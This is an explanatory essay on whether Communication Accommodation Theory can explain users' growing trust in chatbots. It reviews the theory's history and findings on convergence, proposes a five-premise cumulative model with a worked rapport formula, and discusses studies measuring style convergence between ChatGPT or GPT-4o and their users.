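# Communication Accommodation Theory and Trust in Chatbots: Does Repeated Convergence Explain Why Users Find Them Trustworthy and Honest?

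## What Communication Accommodation Theory says

Communication Accommodation Theory is a social psychology theory of how people adjust their communication to the person they are talking to, why they do it, and how the other person reacts. Howard Giles, a Welsh-born social psychologist, began it in the early 1970s with studies of accent. Researchers have since extended it to pauses, gestures, clothes, e-mail and, most recently, conversations with machines. Its best-known idea is that moving towards another person's style tends to improve relations, provided the speaker judges it well. AI chatbots often seem to pick up a user's way of writing within a few messages. If the idea is right, the theory might also explain why people who use chatbots repeatedly come to trust them and believe they are honest.

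Accommodation is the general word for adjusting how one speaks in response to a partner. In an invented example, a student from Liverpool goes to see a professor who talks fast, in a standard English accent. In the first few minutes she converges, as her accent softens and she speeds up. When the professor jokes that nobody from Liverpool ever finishes a degree, she diverges. Her accent comes back stronger than before, and she uses a couple of local words that he won't know. Later he tries to make amends by slowing down and borrowing one of her expressions, but she maintains her style and goes on talking as she was. She does all three within half an hour, with the same listener.

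### From accents to communication in general

Giles earned a doctorate at Bristol in 1971 with a thesis on "accent evaluation and accent change", according to his *Curriculum Vita* (2026). The first two publications on accommodation followed in 1973. One showed people's accents converging in an interview, according to *Speech Accommodation Theory*, by Giles, Mulac and colleagues. The other, which Giles wrote with Donald Taylor and Richard Bourhis, was set in Canada and examined a much bigger difference between speakers, that between English and French.

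Giles described the Canadian experiment in detail in *A New Approach to the Dynamics of Speech* (1979). Bilingual English-Canadian students at McGill University listened to a French-Canadian student describing a simple harbour scene and had to draw it. Some heard the description in French, some in a mixture of the two languages, some in fluent English with a French-Canadian accent, and some in halting English full of pauses and small mistakes. An apparent slip with the tape recorder let them overhear that the speaker knew they were bilingual and had chosen the language freely. The listeners who heard halting English thought best of the speaker, whom they saw as considerate and keen to bridge the gap between the two communities. They were also the most likely to use French when they recorded a description for him in return.

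The fluent speaker's English was presumably closer to the listeners' own, so if similarity were all that mattered, they should have preferred him. Instead, they seem to have rewarded effort. That result is hard to apply to a chatbot, which can produce one style about as easily as another.

Giles complained that the linguistics of the day described which style people use in which setting but, beyond social rules, explained little about why. It made the speaker look like a "sociolinguistic automaton". To account for moods, motives and loyalties, he borrowed from social psychology. He drew first on Donn Byrne's work on similarity and attraction, according to which the more alike two people are, the more likely they are to like each other. Convergence is therefore a way of becoming more likeable. He also drew on social exchange theory, in which people weigh rewards against costs. A speaker will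 converge when the approval is worth the effort and the possible loss of identity.

Similarity-attraction did not easily explain divergence. Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005) point out in *Communication Accommodation Theory* that, on this idea alone, someone who diverges must want to be disliked, or at least not care much about approval. That doesn't fit the student from Liverpool, who is standing up for something. From 1978 Giles therefore drew on the social identity theory of Henri Tajfel and John Turner. It holds that people get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, and look for ways, such as accent or language, in which their own group compares well with others. Giles also used attribution theory, Fritz Heider and Harold Kelley's work on how people explain each other's behaviour, to account for how listeners judge a shift in style partly by the motive they see behind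 it.

The theory's basis therefore expanded, and similarity-attraction is still the usual explanation of why people converge. Social identity mainly explains divergence and maintenance. Gallois and colleagues warn against reading too much into this division. A speaker can converge on a group's way of talking as well as on a person's, and can diverge from someone out of personal dislike.

Communication accommodation theory was called speech accommodation theory until 1987, when a chapter that still had "speech" in its title introduced the new name. The change reflected an interest in gesture, posture and the management of whole conversations. The theory also grew from six formal propositions in 1982 to seventeen by 1995, according to Gallois and colleagues, who admit that parsimony had become a major concern. A theory with that many propositions can explain most results after the fact, which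 is a reason to specify in advance what it predicts about chatbots.

Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, now describe eleven principles and seven overlapping stages in the theory's development. The seventh stage concerns technology, including machines as conversational partners. One of the principles is that well-calibrated accommodation reduces social distance and improves rapport, while poorly calibrated accommodation does the reverse. This principle is central to any explanation of trust in chatbots. They also note that closely related phenomena go by other names, including mimicry, entrainment, linguistic alignment and language style matching. Much of the relevant evidence comes from researchers who never mention the theory.

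### Towards, away, or neither

Convergence means adjusting one's communication to be more like the other person's. It can involve almost any measurable feature of communication. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) includes speech rate, length of utterance, loudness, pauses, nodding, posture and self-disclosure in its list. One of its examples is John Dean, the White House counsel whose vocabulary at the Watergate hearings became more or less formal depending on which senator was questioning him.

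Divergence means shifting one's speech away from the other person's. The standard example is an experiment that Bourhis and Giles published in 1977. The participants cared a great deal about being Welsh and were learning the language, which only about a quarter of the population could speak. During a weekly class in a language laboratory, a man with a very English voice asked them questions over their headphones, supposedly for a survey about ways of learning a second language. He began neutrally, then arrogantly asked why they were bothering with "a dying language with a dismal future". Their Welsh accents became broader than in their earlier answers, and some people began using Welsh words. One woman was silent for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude Welsh verb into the microphone.

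The participants were strongly attached to the language and had just heard it insulted, so the experiment shows that divergence can happen, but not how common it is. A later study in Belgium gives a better idea of when people diverge. Flemish students heard a hostile question in English from a French-speaking Belgian. Only half of them switched into Flemish, and only when the experimenter had stressed everybody's group membership and they had known from the start that the man opposed Flemish aims. When he asked the question in French, nearly all of them switched.

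Maintenance means keeping one's usual way of communicating regardless of what the partner does. Giles (2016), in *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory*, cites a study in which a woman stopped bilingual pedestrians in Montreal to ask for directions. When she asked in French, nearly half of the native English speakers answered in English. Listeners often react badly to maintenance, much as they do to divergence.

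Convergence can be full or partial. If one person talks at 50 words a minute and the other at 100, the slower speaker converges fully by speeding up to 100 and partially by speeding up to 75. Convergence can also be symmetrical, when both people adjust, or asymmetrical, when only one does. Giles and colleagues describe an asymmetrical case in a study of Americans talking with Japanese partners, who say "mmhm" and "uh-huh" far more often than Americans do. The Americans increased their use of these responses, while the Japanese kept to their usual level.

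People can converge on one thing while diverging on another. In Montreal in the 1970s, French-Canadian shoppers sometimes used fluent English to ask an English-speaking shop assistant for a French-speaking one, matching the assistant's language while snubbing the assistant. Convergence in the theory is not entirely limited to form. The 1991 catalogue lists expressing solidarity in opinions, and Giles in 1979 mentioned laughing at other people's tasteless jokes and "sometimes even agreeing with their dubious statements" as everyday parallels to a shift of accent. The term can therefore cover both writing like the user and agreeing with the user, which are very different things for a chatbot to do.

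The theory also distinguishes objective accommodation, a shift that a researcher can measure, from subjective accommodation, a shift that one of the participants believes is taking place. The two can go in opposite directions, as Jitendra Thakerar, Giles and Jenny Cheshire found in 1982 with pairs of people of unequal status. The higher-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard, while the lower-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. The measurements showed the pairs diverging, but each person thought he or she was converging, because each was aiming at a stereotype of how the other sort of person talks.

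Listeners can also misjudge convergence. Black West Indian immigrants in one British city believed that they were converging on local white speech, and they had come to sound indistinguishable from local whites. But the white listeners thought the immigrants were adopting a working-class urban dialect that they themselves were trying to lose. A speaker's intention can also differ from what a linguist would measure. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, describe Castilian speakers in Catalonia who tried speaking Catalan and were answered in Castilian. A linguist would score the reply as convergence, but the Catalans meant to keep outsiders from sharing their language, and the Castilians felt it that way. A study that counts matching words between a user and a chatbot measures only objective accommodation, while rapport presumably depends on what the user notices.

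Overaccommodation is adjustment that the recipient feels goes too far. Underaccommodation is adjustment that the recipient feels doesn't go far enough, as when a doctor explains a diagnosis to a frightened patient as she would to a colleague. Some nurses in homes for the elderly used baby talk with residents regardless of their abilities. Residents who could manage for themselves found it demeaning, while others who were much less able found it comforting.

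Speakers can converge too much. In a 1979 experiment by Giles and Philip Smith, listeners found a speaker patronising when he converged on pronunciation, speech rate and content, and preferred convergence on rate and content alone. Giles and Smith concluded that people have a preferred level of convergence and rate a speaker lower for exceeding it. The theory therefore predicts that a listener's opinion of a speaker rises with convergence up to some point short of full imitation and then falls, but it doesn't predict where that point is for a given listener.

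### Why people adjust, and to whom

Giles first proposed that people converge to win approval. People who want to be liked should therefore converge more, and on the whole they do. Speakers who score high on a test of the need for approval match a partner's loudness and pauses more closely than others do. The wish for approval may even affect how people hear a voice. Knud Larsen, Harry Martin and Giles played 73 people a recording of a poem read by someone with a lisp. They told some of them that the reader was a Dr. Henderson from another university, who would soon join them to discuss their reactions. Those people heard less of a lisp, and thought the voice more like their own, than the people who expected no meeting.

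A second motive is efficiency. Two people who use the same words at the same pace find each other easier to follow and predict. Divergence can also make a conversation more efficient, as when a therapist talks less to get a patient to talk more. The remaining motive, identity, usually discourages convergence. Giles and Ogay imagine a student who picks up a professor's way of speaking. The professor may think him unusually competent, but the other students may think him a traitor.

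Status affects convergence because it affects who needs whose approval. In role-playing exercises in a bilingual workplace in Quebec, foremen converged more on managers' language than on workers', and managers more on senior managers' than on foremen's. Salespeople in Taiwan converged on customers more than customers did on them. The television interviewer Larry King shifted the pitch of his voice towards President Clinton's, whereas Vice-President Dan Quayle shifted his towards King's. People also converge downwards, which is riskier because it can seem condescending, as it may when a professor uses slang with students. But it can also be welcome. After Japan's defeat in the Pacific War, Emperor Hirohito spent eight years touring the country and speaking in an informal, ordinary style, at times to excess, and the public loved it.

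Prestige also makes the evidence on similarity harder to interpret. Giles and Kathryn Farrar sent one interviewer round a lower-middle-class housing estate in the London region with a questionnaire about inflation. She used a standard accent at half of the doors and a mild Cockney one at the rest, with identical wording. Housewives who heard the standard accent wrote 49 per cent more. The Cockney accent was probably closer to their own, so the less similar accent got the better response. A job applicant who adopts an interviewer's prestigious accent may be benefiting from the prestige, the similarity or both, and the result won't show which.

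### What convergence improves

With those qualifications, people generally respond well to convergence. The findings that Giles and colleagues reviewed in 1991 link it, or similarity of speech more broadly, to social attractiveness, warmth, cooperativeness, supportiveness and being easy to understand. Interviewers rated students as more competent when the students matched the interviewers' speech rate and response time. In one experiment, a man matched some people's speech rate but not others'. Those he matched felt closer to him and were more willing to volunteer help when he asked for it.

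Most of this evidence comes from short laboratory meetings, and honesty is not among the effects listed. A speaker can seem warm or competent without seeming truthful. By 2016, Giles had added rapport, compliance and credibility to the list. Credibility is the closest of these to honesty, but people can find a speaker credible because he seems expert, without having judged his sincerity. In studies of police and civilians in seven countries and territories, from China to Guam, trust links civilians' perception of an officer as accommodating to their compliance with the police. These studies rely on civilians' impressions of the officers, which need not correspond to any measured change in how the officers spoke. There is also contrary evidence that native speakers sometimes distrust a foreigner who speaks their language too perfectly.

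### What a chatbot is

Engineers were interested in these findings well before current chatbots existed. Giles mentions a spoken dialogue system called Gracie, which detected emotion in a user's voice and adjusted the emotional tone of its replies to suit. Users felt more rapport with Gracie than with two comparison systems.

Gracie's designers built that behaviour in deliberately. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can acquire it less directly. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict how a passage will continue. Its developers then train it further, partly on human ratings. People compare or score possible replies, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If raters like answers that echo the tone of the question, the model can end up echoing tone without anyone having asked for it. This can happen even if the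 model has no desire for approval, which is roughly what the ratings measure.

During a conversation, the model works from the text so far, including the user's spelling, sentence length and expressed mood. It does not ordinarily learn from the exchange in any lasting way. The next conversation starts from the same trained model, and only the user remembers the last one unless the product has a memory feature, which saves notes or passages from earlier chats and adds them to the text the model works from. Such a feature could give the chatbot something like the shared history that, in the theory, affects how two people begin their next meeting.

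## How accommodation could build up across encounters

The theory takes shared history into account. In 2005 Gallois and colleagues described a conversation as a path from one state of mind to another, with the end of one conversation feeding into the start of the next. This is the closest the theory comes to an account of repeated encounters. Coupland and others had introduced the path in 1988, in work on how people talk to the elderly, to replace a list of separate propositions about convergence and divergence.

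### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the student from Liverpool has to see the professor again a week later. She arrives with an initial orientation, which is a readiness to treat him as an individual or as a member of a group, and to accommodate to him or not. This orientation depends on how their two groups get on, the norms of the setting and her history with him. After his joke about Liverpool, she probably sees him as a member of a group rather than as an individual, and doesn't want to accommodate to him.

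Once they start talking, her orientation turns into an intention that can change from minute to minute. Gallois and colleagues call this psychological accommodation, and it guides her choice of strategy. Besides copying his style, she can make herself easier to understand, share the choice of topics, offer reassurance, protect his dignity, or use interruptions and titles to keep him in his role. The professor hears only her behaviour, which doesn't reliably reveal her strategy. For example, she may change the subject to be considerate or to take control.

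This time the professor slows down, asks about her essay and keeps off the subject of Liverpool. She has to explain his behaviour to herself. Perhaps he regrets the joke, or perhaps the department has spoken to him. Her explanation, an attribution, affects how she evaluates him and the meeting. She leaves with intentions about whether to come back and how to behave if she does, and these help set her initial orientation for a third meeting. Gallois and colleagues describe a cycle that ends in "future intentions, which influence initial orientation in the next iteration". The professor goes through his own cycle at the same time.

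Three of the eleven propositions in the 2005 version connect one meeting to the next. Under proposition 2, a speaker tends to treat a partner as an individual, and to accommodate to them, when the two "share a positive interpersonal history" and no strong group loyalty interferes. A negative history makes the speaker less willing to accommodate. Under proposition 8, when B accommodates to A, A is "likely to interpret the behavior and evaluate B positively", especially if A attributes the behavior to benevolent intent or belongs to the same group as B. Under proposition 10, someone who has evaluated B positively is "likely to have positive intentions toward" further interactions with B. A good evaluation in one meeting therefore helps create the positive history that proposition 2 requires in the next.

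Proposition 10 also covers how far the goodwill spreads. If A regards B as typical of a group, A's good intentions extend to its other members, but if B seems atypical, A's intentions towards the group don't change. A user who gets on well with one chatbot might therefore warm to chatbots in general, including the next product she tries, or she might decide that this one is an exception.

History can also change how people interpret the same behaviour. Gallois and colleagues note that people often take overaccommodation for ordinary, welcome accommodation when they have a positive history with the speaker and are not thinking about group differences. A compliment that would seem ingratiating from a stranger can seem friendly from an old acquaintance. If this also happens with chatbots, each pleasant conversation would make users more likely to enjoy the next one.

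But the cycle doesn't guarantee growth. Gallois and colleagues warn that unexpected behaviour, or a sudden awareness of some norm, can make a speaker stop accommodating mid-conversation, and that the path has "many twists and turns". The propositions also concern whether an evaluation is good or bad, not how much it increases, so they would still hold if someone liked a speaker just as much after the fiftieth encounter as after the first.

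### Long-term change in language

Researchers have also written about accommodation over years, but mostly about its effect on language. In 1991 Giles and colleagues called everyday convergences in important social networks "the breeding ground for longer-term shifts" in how individuals and groups use language. In New York, for example, Puerto Ricans and Black people agreed that Black people had more power and prestige, and Puerto Ricans adopted Black speech far more often than the reverse. In Thailand, many people who worked in tourism became proficient in their customers' languages, while many tourists learned little or no Thai. Giles and colleagues thought long-term accommodation might develop differently in different situations, and recommended studying it by following the same people over time. They also wrote that speakers need approval more when they might meet a stranger again. Expecting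 a second encounter may therefore affect how much people converge in the first.

In *Dialects in Contact* (1986), the linguist Peter Trudgill proposed that pronunciations spread from one city to another because speakers accommodate to each other face to face. If a speaker does this often enough, the change "may in time become permanent". For example, a British couple living in the United States might say "sidewalk" to their American neighbours. Once they say it to each other at home, with no Americans present, they are no longer accommodating, because the word has become their own. Trudgill said he didn't know how often a speaker had to accommodate before a change became permanent, but he assumed that there was some threshold and that people would vary enormously in how long they took to reach it.

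Trudgill thought that the process needed a partner who could respond. London pronunciations reach Norwich before Sheffield, and Sheffield before Newcastle, but if television spread them, they would arrive everywhere at once. He pointed out that people don't talk to the television set, and even if they do, "it cannot hear them". Viewers do copy new words and fashionable expressions from television, but it has hardly any effect on their grammar or sound system. A chatbot doesn't fit this distinction neatly because it reaches millions of people, as television does, but also replies to each of them.

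Many linguists accept Trudgill's idea that repeated short-term accommodation adds up to long-term change, but Ruch and de Benito Moreno (2023), in *Linguistic accommodation*, found little evidence for it. They knew of only one study that had systematically compared changes over short and long periods. Sonderegger and colleagues followed the pronunciation of twelve contestants on the British version of *Big Brother*, a television show in which people live together in a house and talk only to each other. All the contestants varied from day to day on all five features studied, but for many of them this variation never settled into a stable pattern. The only clear convergence was between two people who had become close.

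Long-term accommodation can also reverse. The British journalist Alistair Cooke moved to the United States, shifted towards an American accent, and went back to a British one later in life. In a Swiss study of 18 people who had moved from the canton of Valais to Berne, five used fewer Bernese forms after two years than they had shortly after arriving. Frequent contact alone is evidently not enough to sustain convergence.

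The claim that trust accumulates through repeated convergence is therefore a large extension of the theory. Trudgill was explaining a change in the speaker's own habits, whereas trust is the listener's judgement. The 2005 cycle does involve the listener's judgement, but it ends in an intention to meet again and to accommodate, and people can want to meet someone again without believing what that person says.

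### The five premises

Gallois and Giles had conceded in 1998 that the theory had become too complex to test as a whole. They advised researchers to develop "mini-theories" for the contexts they work in. One mini-theory, for a person who uses the same chatbot repeatedly, might go by the name of the cumulative-convergence account. It has five premises:

1. The chatbot converges on the user's way of communicating.
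2. The user notices the convergence, or at least feels its effect, and judges it favourably.
3. The user credits the convergence to good intent.
4. The favourable judgement carries over to the next encounter and grows with repetition.
5. The resulting rapport becomes trust, including a belief that the chatbot is honest.

The second premise covers what users feel as well as what they notice, because a user may find a chatbot easy to talk to without realising that its sentences have become about as long as hers.

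The third premise looks the most doubtful. Simard, Taylor and Giles found in 1976 that listeners responded positively to convergence when they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers, but not when they thought the situation had forced the speaker to converge. The 1987 version of the theory listed the speaker's apparent freedom of choice as another reason for approval. A user who knows that a company has trained its chatbot to please may well conclude that the chatbot had no choice. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) points out that people may converge from social motives or through automatic priming, where reading a word makes them more likely to use it, and that a chatbot has no social motives.

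Users may still credit the chatbot with good intent, because people generally overestimate how much of someone's behaviour comes from personality or intention rather than circumstances. But they tend to attribute outsiders' good behaviour to circumstances. A machine is presumably an outsider, at least for users who think of it as a machine while they are talking to it. These two biases point in opposite directions, so the theory doesn't settle whether users will see good intent. The whole account doesn't depend on this, because in proposition 8 benevolent intent makes a favourable evaluation more likely but isn't strictly necessary.

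The fourth premise requires only one party to remember earlier encounters. If the chatbot has no memory feature, only the user completes the cycle, and the chatbot has to start converging from scratch each time. Rapport could still grow, although the user may find it odd when a chatbot she confided in the day before doesn't recognize her.

The fifth premise has the least basis in the theory. Trudgill cites a finding by Giles and Smith that, in some cultures, speakers who converge on a less prestigious way of talking can seem kinder and more trustworthy. But an impression of trustworthiness is very different from a settled belief, formed over months, that someone tells the truth.

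### A numerical illustration

The fourth premise leaves open how the judgement grows. One simple possibility is that each well-received encounter closes a fixed share of the gap between the user's present rapport and full rapport. This rule is an illustration and not part of Communication Accommodation Theory, but it makes the premise specific enough for researchers to check its consequences.

Let rapport run from 0 to 100. Let R₀ be its starting level, Rₙ its level after n encounters, and k the share of the gap that each encounter closes. Then

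Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ + k(100 − Rₙ₋₁),

and therefore

Rₙ = 100 − (100 − R₀)(1 − k)ⁿ.

Suppose a user starts at 20, and each conversation with a converging chatbot closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 100. The first conversation adds 16 points, bringing her to 36, and the second adds about 13, bringing her to almost 49. The tenth adds only about two.

A chatbot with a fixed style could still be useful and pleasant, so it should also earn some rapport. In the table, it closes a tenth of the gap with each encounter.

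| Encounters | Converging chatbot | Fixed-style chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 36 | 28 | 8 |
| 3 | 59 | 42 | 17 |
| 5 | 74 | 53 | 21 |
| 10 | 91 | 72 | 19 |
| 20 | 99 | 90 | 9 |

One prediction is that growth levels off. Confirming this would be only weak support for the account, because growth could level off for many other reasons. Novelty wears off, people finish learning how to use a product, and a questionnaire has a highest possible score.

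The account also predicts a dose effect, in which users who have had more well-received encounters feel more rapport. Hours of use are only a rough measure of these encounters, because they also include long conversations that irritated the user. Rapport should also grow faster with stronger convergence, until the user begins to experience the convergence as overaccommodation.

A sudden change of style should make rapport fall. The formula can't show this because it covers only encounters that go well, but the fall follows from propositions 9 and 11, under which people negatively evaluate a partner who fails to accommodate and form negative intentions towards further meetings. Suppose an update after the tenth conversation makes the chatbot curt, and the user loses a quarter of her rapport. Her rapport drops from 91 to 69, and even if the old style returns at once, she needs six more good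 conversations to recover. The size of the fall is harder to predict, because a long-standing user has more rapport to lose but may also be more forgiving after a positive history.

The prediction that best distinguishes this account from its rivals is that rapport grows faster with a converging chatbot than with a fixed-style one. If people simply come to trust whatever is useful or familiar, rapport should follow much the same curve with both chatbots, provided they are equally useful. In the table, the difference is 8 points after one conversation, peaks at 21 to 22 after six or seven, and shrinks to 9 after twenty as rapport with both chatbots approaches the same ceiling. Under these assumptions, a study of single conversations would underestimate the effect of convergence, and so might one that measured rapport only after several months. If convergence also raised the ceiling, the difference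 would persist.

### Evidence from conversations between people

The rapport a single conversation produces seems to depend on who converges on whom. *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon* (Muir, Joinson and colleagues, 2016) studied 40 strangers aged 19 to 22. In five-minute face-to-face conversations, twelve "workers" each pitched business ideas to twelve "judges", who could increase the workers' pay. The other 16 people discussed ideas as equals. The researchers measured style by the use of function words, such as pronouns and articles, which people choose with little conscious control. They worked out each person's usual style, then calculated whether that person moved towards or away from the partner's style in each conversation.

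Workers converged in 39 per cent of their conversations and judges in 24 per cent, although divergence was more common than convergence in every group. The more a worker converged, the more rapport the judge reported and the more the judge liked the worker. But workers who converged more felt less rapport with the judge and thought the two of them were less alike. Muir and colleagues suggest that these workers may have been converging reluctantly, for the money, or trying to rescue a conversation that was already going badly.

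The results differed in writing. In *Linguistic Style Accommodation Shapes Impression Formation and Rapport in Computer-Mediated-Communication*, Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise by instant messaging in two experiments, with 54 and 30 people. Between equals, the more one person converged, the more rapport the other felt. A worker's convergence had no detectable effect on the judge's impression. When judges converged on workers, the workers felt less rapport with them, perhaps because they didn't expect somebody with power over their pay to write like them.

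People mostly communicate with chatbots in writing, so the second set of results is probably more relevant. It suggests that the effect of convergence depends on how the user sees the chatbot. If she sees it as an equal, convergence should help. If she sees it as an assistant trying to please her, convergence may make no difference, and if she sees it as an authority, it may even do harm. The same user might see it in all three ways in a single day.

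Muir and colleagues also checked whether people in the first messaging experiment converged more as the session went on. Convergence neither increased nor decreased over 13 or 14 consecutive conversations, and within each conversation the partners' styles became slightly less alike with every turn. The experiment is a weak test of carry-over because everyone had a new partner each time, and so no shared history. The researchers did not control how people wrote or spoke in any of these experiments, so a pleasant conversation may have caused the convergence rather than the other way round.

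Romantic couples do have a shared history. In *Do New Romantic Couples Use More Similar Language over Time?*, Brinberg and Ram (2021) analysed more than a million text messages that 41 college-age couples sent each other during their first year of dating. They compared the partners' messages day by day on function words, meaning, and overall similarity of wording. On all three measures, the partners became more alike quickly at first, then more slowly until the similarity levelled off. Brinberg and Ram describe this as "exponential growth to an asymptote", the same shape as the curve in the numerical illustration.

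The curve shows that two people's language can grow more similar over months, which did not happen among the contestants in the *Big Brother* house. But it measures similarity, not trust, so it is mainly evidence about whether convergence continues, and much weaker evidence about how convergence affects the listener's judgement. Some of the increase may not be accommodation, because a couple who start to share friends, plans and a home have more of the same things to write about.

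*Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability* (Ireland et al., 2011) examined 40 speed dates. Both people wanted to meet again in a third of the pairs with above-average matching of function words, compared with 9 per cent of the other pairs. Wanting to meet again is very close to the future intentions in the 2005 cycle. Among 86 couples who were already together, closer matching in their instant messages predicted a more stable relationship three months later. Stability is probably related to trust, but people also stay with partners they don't trust.

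These studies also leave the direction of cause uncertain. In experiments that Giles and colleagues reviewed in 1991, people who believed they had similar attitudes and personalities converged more on each other's pauses than people who thought they were different. Feeling close to someone may therefore produce convergence as well as result from it. The two are very hard to separate in couples, because researchers can't control how one partner writes to the other for a year. With a chatbot, researchers can assign some users a version that converges and others a version that doesn't, and follow both groups for as long as they are willing to take part.

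## Whether chatbots and users converge on each other

The first premise of the cumulative-convergence account is that the chatbot moves towards the user's way of communicating. It is the easiest of the five to check, because every chat leaves a transcript, but a user can still misjudge what has happened. Suppose someone has used the same chatbot every day for six months and feels that it now talks the way she does. The chatbot may have moved towards her, or she may have moved towards it by writing longer sentences and dropping her exclamation marks. It may also be that neither has changed, and she has got used to a style that seemed stiff in the first week.

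Communication Accommodation Theory deals with cases in which somebody adjusts their style, and only an adjustment by the chatbot would support the premise that chatbots converge on users. "Exposure to a chatbot's style" is a broader description that could also cover cases in which only the user adjusts, or nobody does. The theory calls never adjusting "maintenance" and expects listeners to react to it rather badly. If users warm to a chatbot whose style is fixed, the explanation must therefore lie elsewhere, such as in a general liking for what is familiar. A transcript can't show this effect, because nothing in the text changes.

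### How researchers measure convergence

A common measure is language style matching, which Ireland and colleagues used in their work on speed dates and couples. It compares how often two people use function words, one category at a time. For a single category, the score is

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b),

where a and b are the percentages of each person's words that belong to the category. Researchers usually average the scores for several categories.

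Suppose personal pronouns make up 10 per cent of a user's message and 6 per cent of the chatbot's reply. The score is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. If the chatbot's next reply rises to 8 per cent and the user stays at 10, the score rises to 1 − 2/18, or 0.89. But it would also rise to 0.89 if the chatbot stayed at 6 per cent and the user dropped to 7.5. Because the formula treats the two parties alike, we can't tell from the score which of them changed.

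The formula also gives odd results for short messages. One pronoun in an 18-word message is more than 5 per cent of the words. If only one party uses a category of words, the score is zero, and if neither does, the formula divides zero by zero. Some researchers avoid this by adding 0.0001 to the denominator, which makes the score 1, so two messages without pronouns count as a perfect match.

A high similarity score isn't enough to show convergence. Any two people writing English use "the" often, and two people discussing a tax return will write somewhat alike without adjusting to each other. Researchers need a baseline, and they can get one by pairing each message with a reply from someone else's conversation. If real pairs average 0.80 and shuffled pairs average 0.74, only the difference of 0.06 is specific to the conversation. Even that may partly reflect a shared topic, unless the shuffled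 replies come from conversations about the same topic.

### Real conversations with GPT-4o

In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Pengbo Chen, Huining Guan and Eui Jun Jeong measured how much users and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, adapted to each other's wording. They used 1,319 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. For every message, they calculated the rates of ten kinds of function word. They then used cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the ten rates, to measure how closely the message resembled the other party's previous one and how closely it resembled a random one from another conversation, the shuffled baseline. They measured adaptation as the difference between the two similarities.

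GPT-4o's gap was widest in its first reply, at 0.171. Over the next ten replies it averaged 0.068, with no trend. The users' gap was narrower, averaging 0.037, but it widened by about 0.004 per turn, with the fitted line rising from roughly 0.02 to roughly 0.05 over the ten turns. GPT-4o therefore adapted almost immediately and then levelled off, while the users moved gradually towards it.

The first-reply figure may exaggerate how much GPT-4o adapted. Half of all user messages had 18 words or fewer, but the average was 324 because some people pasted in very long texts. If someone pastes in a letter and asks for corrections, the reply will resemble the letter whatever the chatbot's usual style. Comparing these replies with random ones doesn't remove this effect, because the random replies came from conversations on any topic. Chen and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that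 some users had memory settings or standing instructions that don't appear in the transcripts. They interpret the drop from 0.171 to 0.068 as the model settling, but it could also be described as the chatbot matching the user very closely at first and then less so.

Users drifted only in their use of "you" words and "I" words. Their use of articles, prepositions and conjunctions showed no trend. Chen and colleagues think this counts against simple priming, which should affect every category. They suggest instead that users gradually present themselves differently, although they accept that priming might be stronger for socially important words.

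They also offer a more mundane explanation for the "I" words. People talk about themselves less as a conversation goes on, and GPT-4o seldom uses "I", so users would end up closer to it without trying. But every reply in the shuffled pool also came from GPT-4o, so users who were only drifting towards its general style should have become more like those replies too. Instead, their overall similarity to those replies stayed flat. Users seem to have been responding to something in their own conversations, though the figures don't show what.

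The drift is small. Similarity rose in only 50.2 per cent of the conversations. There was no drift in the 465 conversations about coding. Drift was strongest, at 0.008 per turn, in the 626 conversations that fitted none of the researchers' topics, a mixture of translation, brainstorming, role-play and casual talk. Rapport probably matters more in some of these conversations than in debugging. Only 22 conversations were about advice, where rapport might matter most.

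Users may not start from their ordinary style either. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of customer-service chats in which people's opening messages were 14.5 per cent less polite to an AI assistant than to a human one. A user who later becomes more polite may be returning to her normal manners without any influence from the chatbot.

### Whether people do the same with each other

For comparison, Chen and colleagues analysed 500 telephone calls from Switchboard, a collection of conversations between strangers on assigned topics. The speakers' function words were less similar to their partner's than to a random speaker's, by 0.031. That may be because people on the phone take different roles, such as one telling a story while the other mostly says "uh-huh".

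The callers may also have grown less alike as they talked, but the evidence is marginal. The researchers fitted a trend to each call, and the average trend was downwards (p = 0.022). If there were no real trend, chance would produce one at least this strong about 2% of the time. They also tested whether the gap with the shuffled baseline had changed, and the p-value was 0.055, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

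Even a clear decline would be hard to compare with the GPT-4o results, because the telephone turns were spoken and half of them had 11 words or fewer. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison needs written conversations between people. The messaging experiments by Muir and colleagues allow a small comparison of this kind, and the partners' styles also became slightly less alike with every turn in those experiments.

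Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used larger written collections and a measure that separates the two directions. It asks how much more likely a reply is to contain some feature when the message before it contains that feature:

Convergence = P(reply has it, given that the message has it) − P(reply has it).

Suppose half of a chatbot's replies contain a negation such as "not", but 71 per cent do when the user's message contains one. The chatbot's score is the difference, 0.21. Blevins found about that score for ChatGPT and 0.08 for its users.

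Blevins applied the measure to nearly 35,000 WildChat conversations in eight languages, all with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and compared them with two English collections of conversations between people, DailyDialog (everyday dialogues) and the Ubuntu collection (from a technical support channel).

| Who is converging (English) | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, towards users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
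| Users, towards ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| Ubuntu users asking for help | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| Ubuntu users giving help | 0.020 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT converged on function words about twice as much as its users did. *Who Accommodates Whom?* also found that the chatbot adapted roughly twice as much as the user. The average scores in the two studies are almost the same, but this is a coincidence because the scales are different. ChatGPT also converged more than its users in all eight languages. Its function-word score ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, and the users' from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian.

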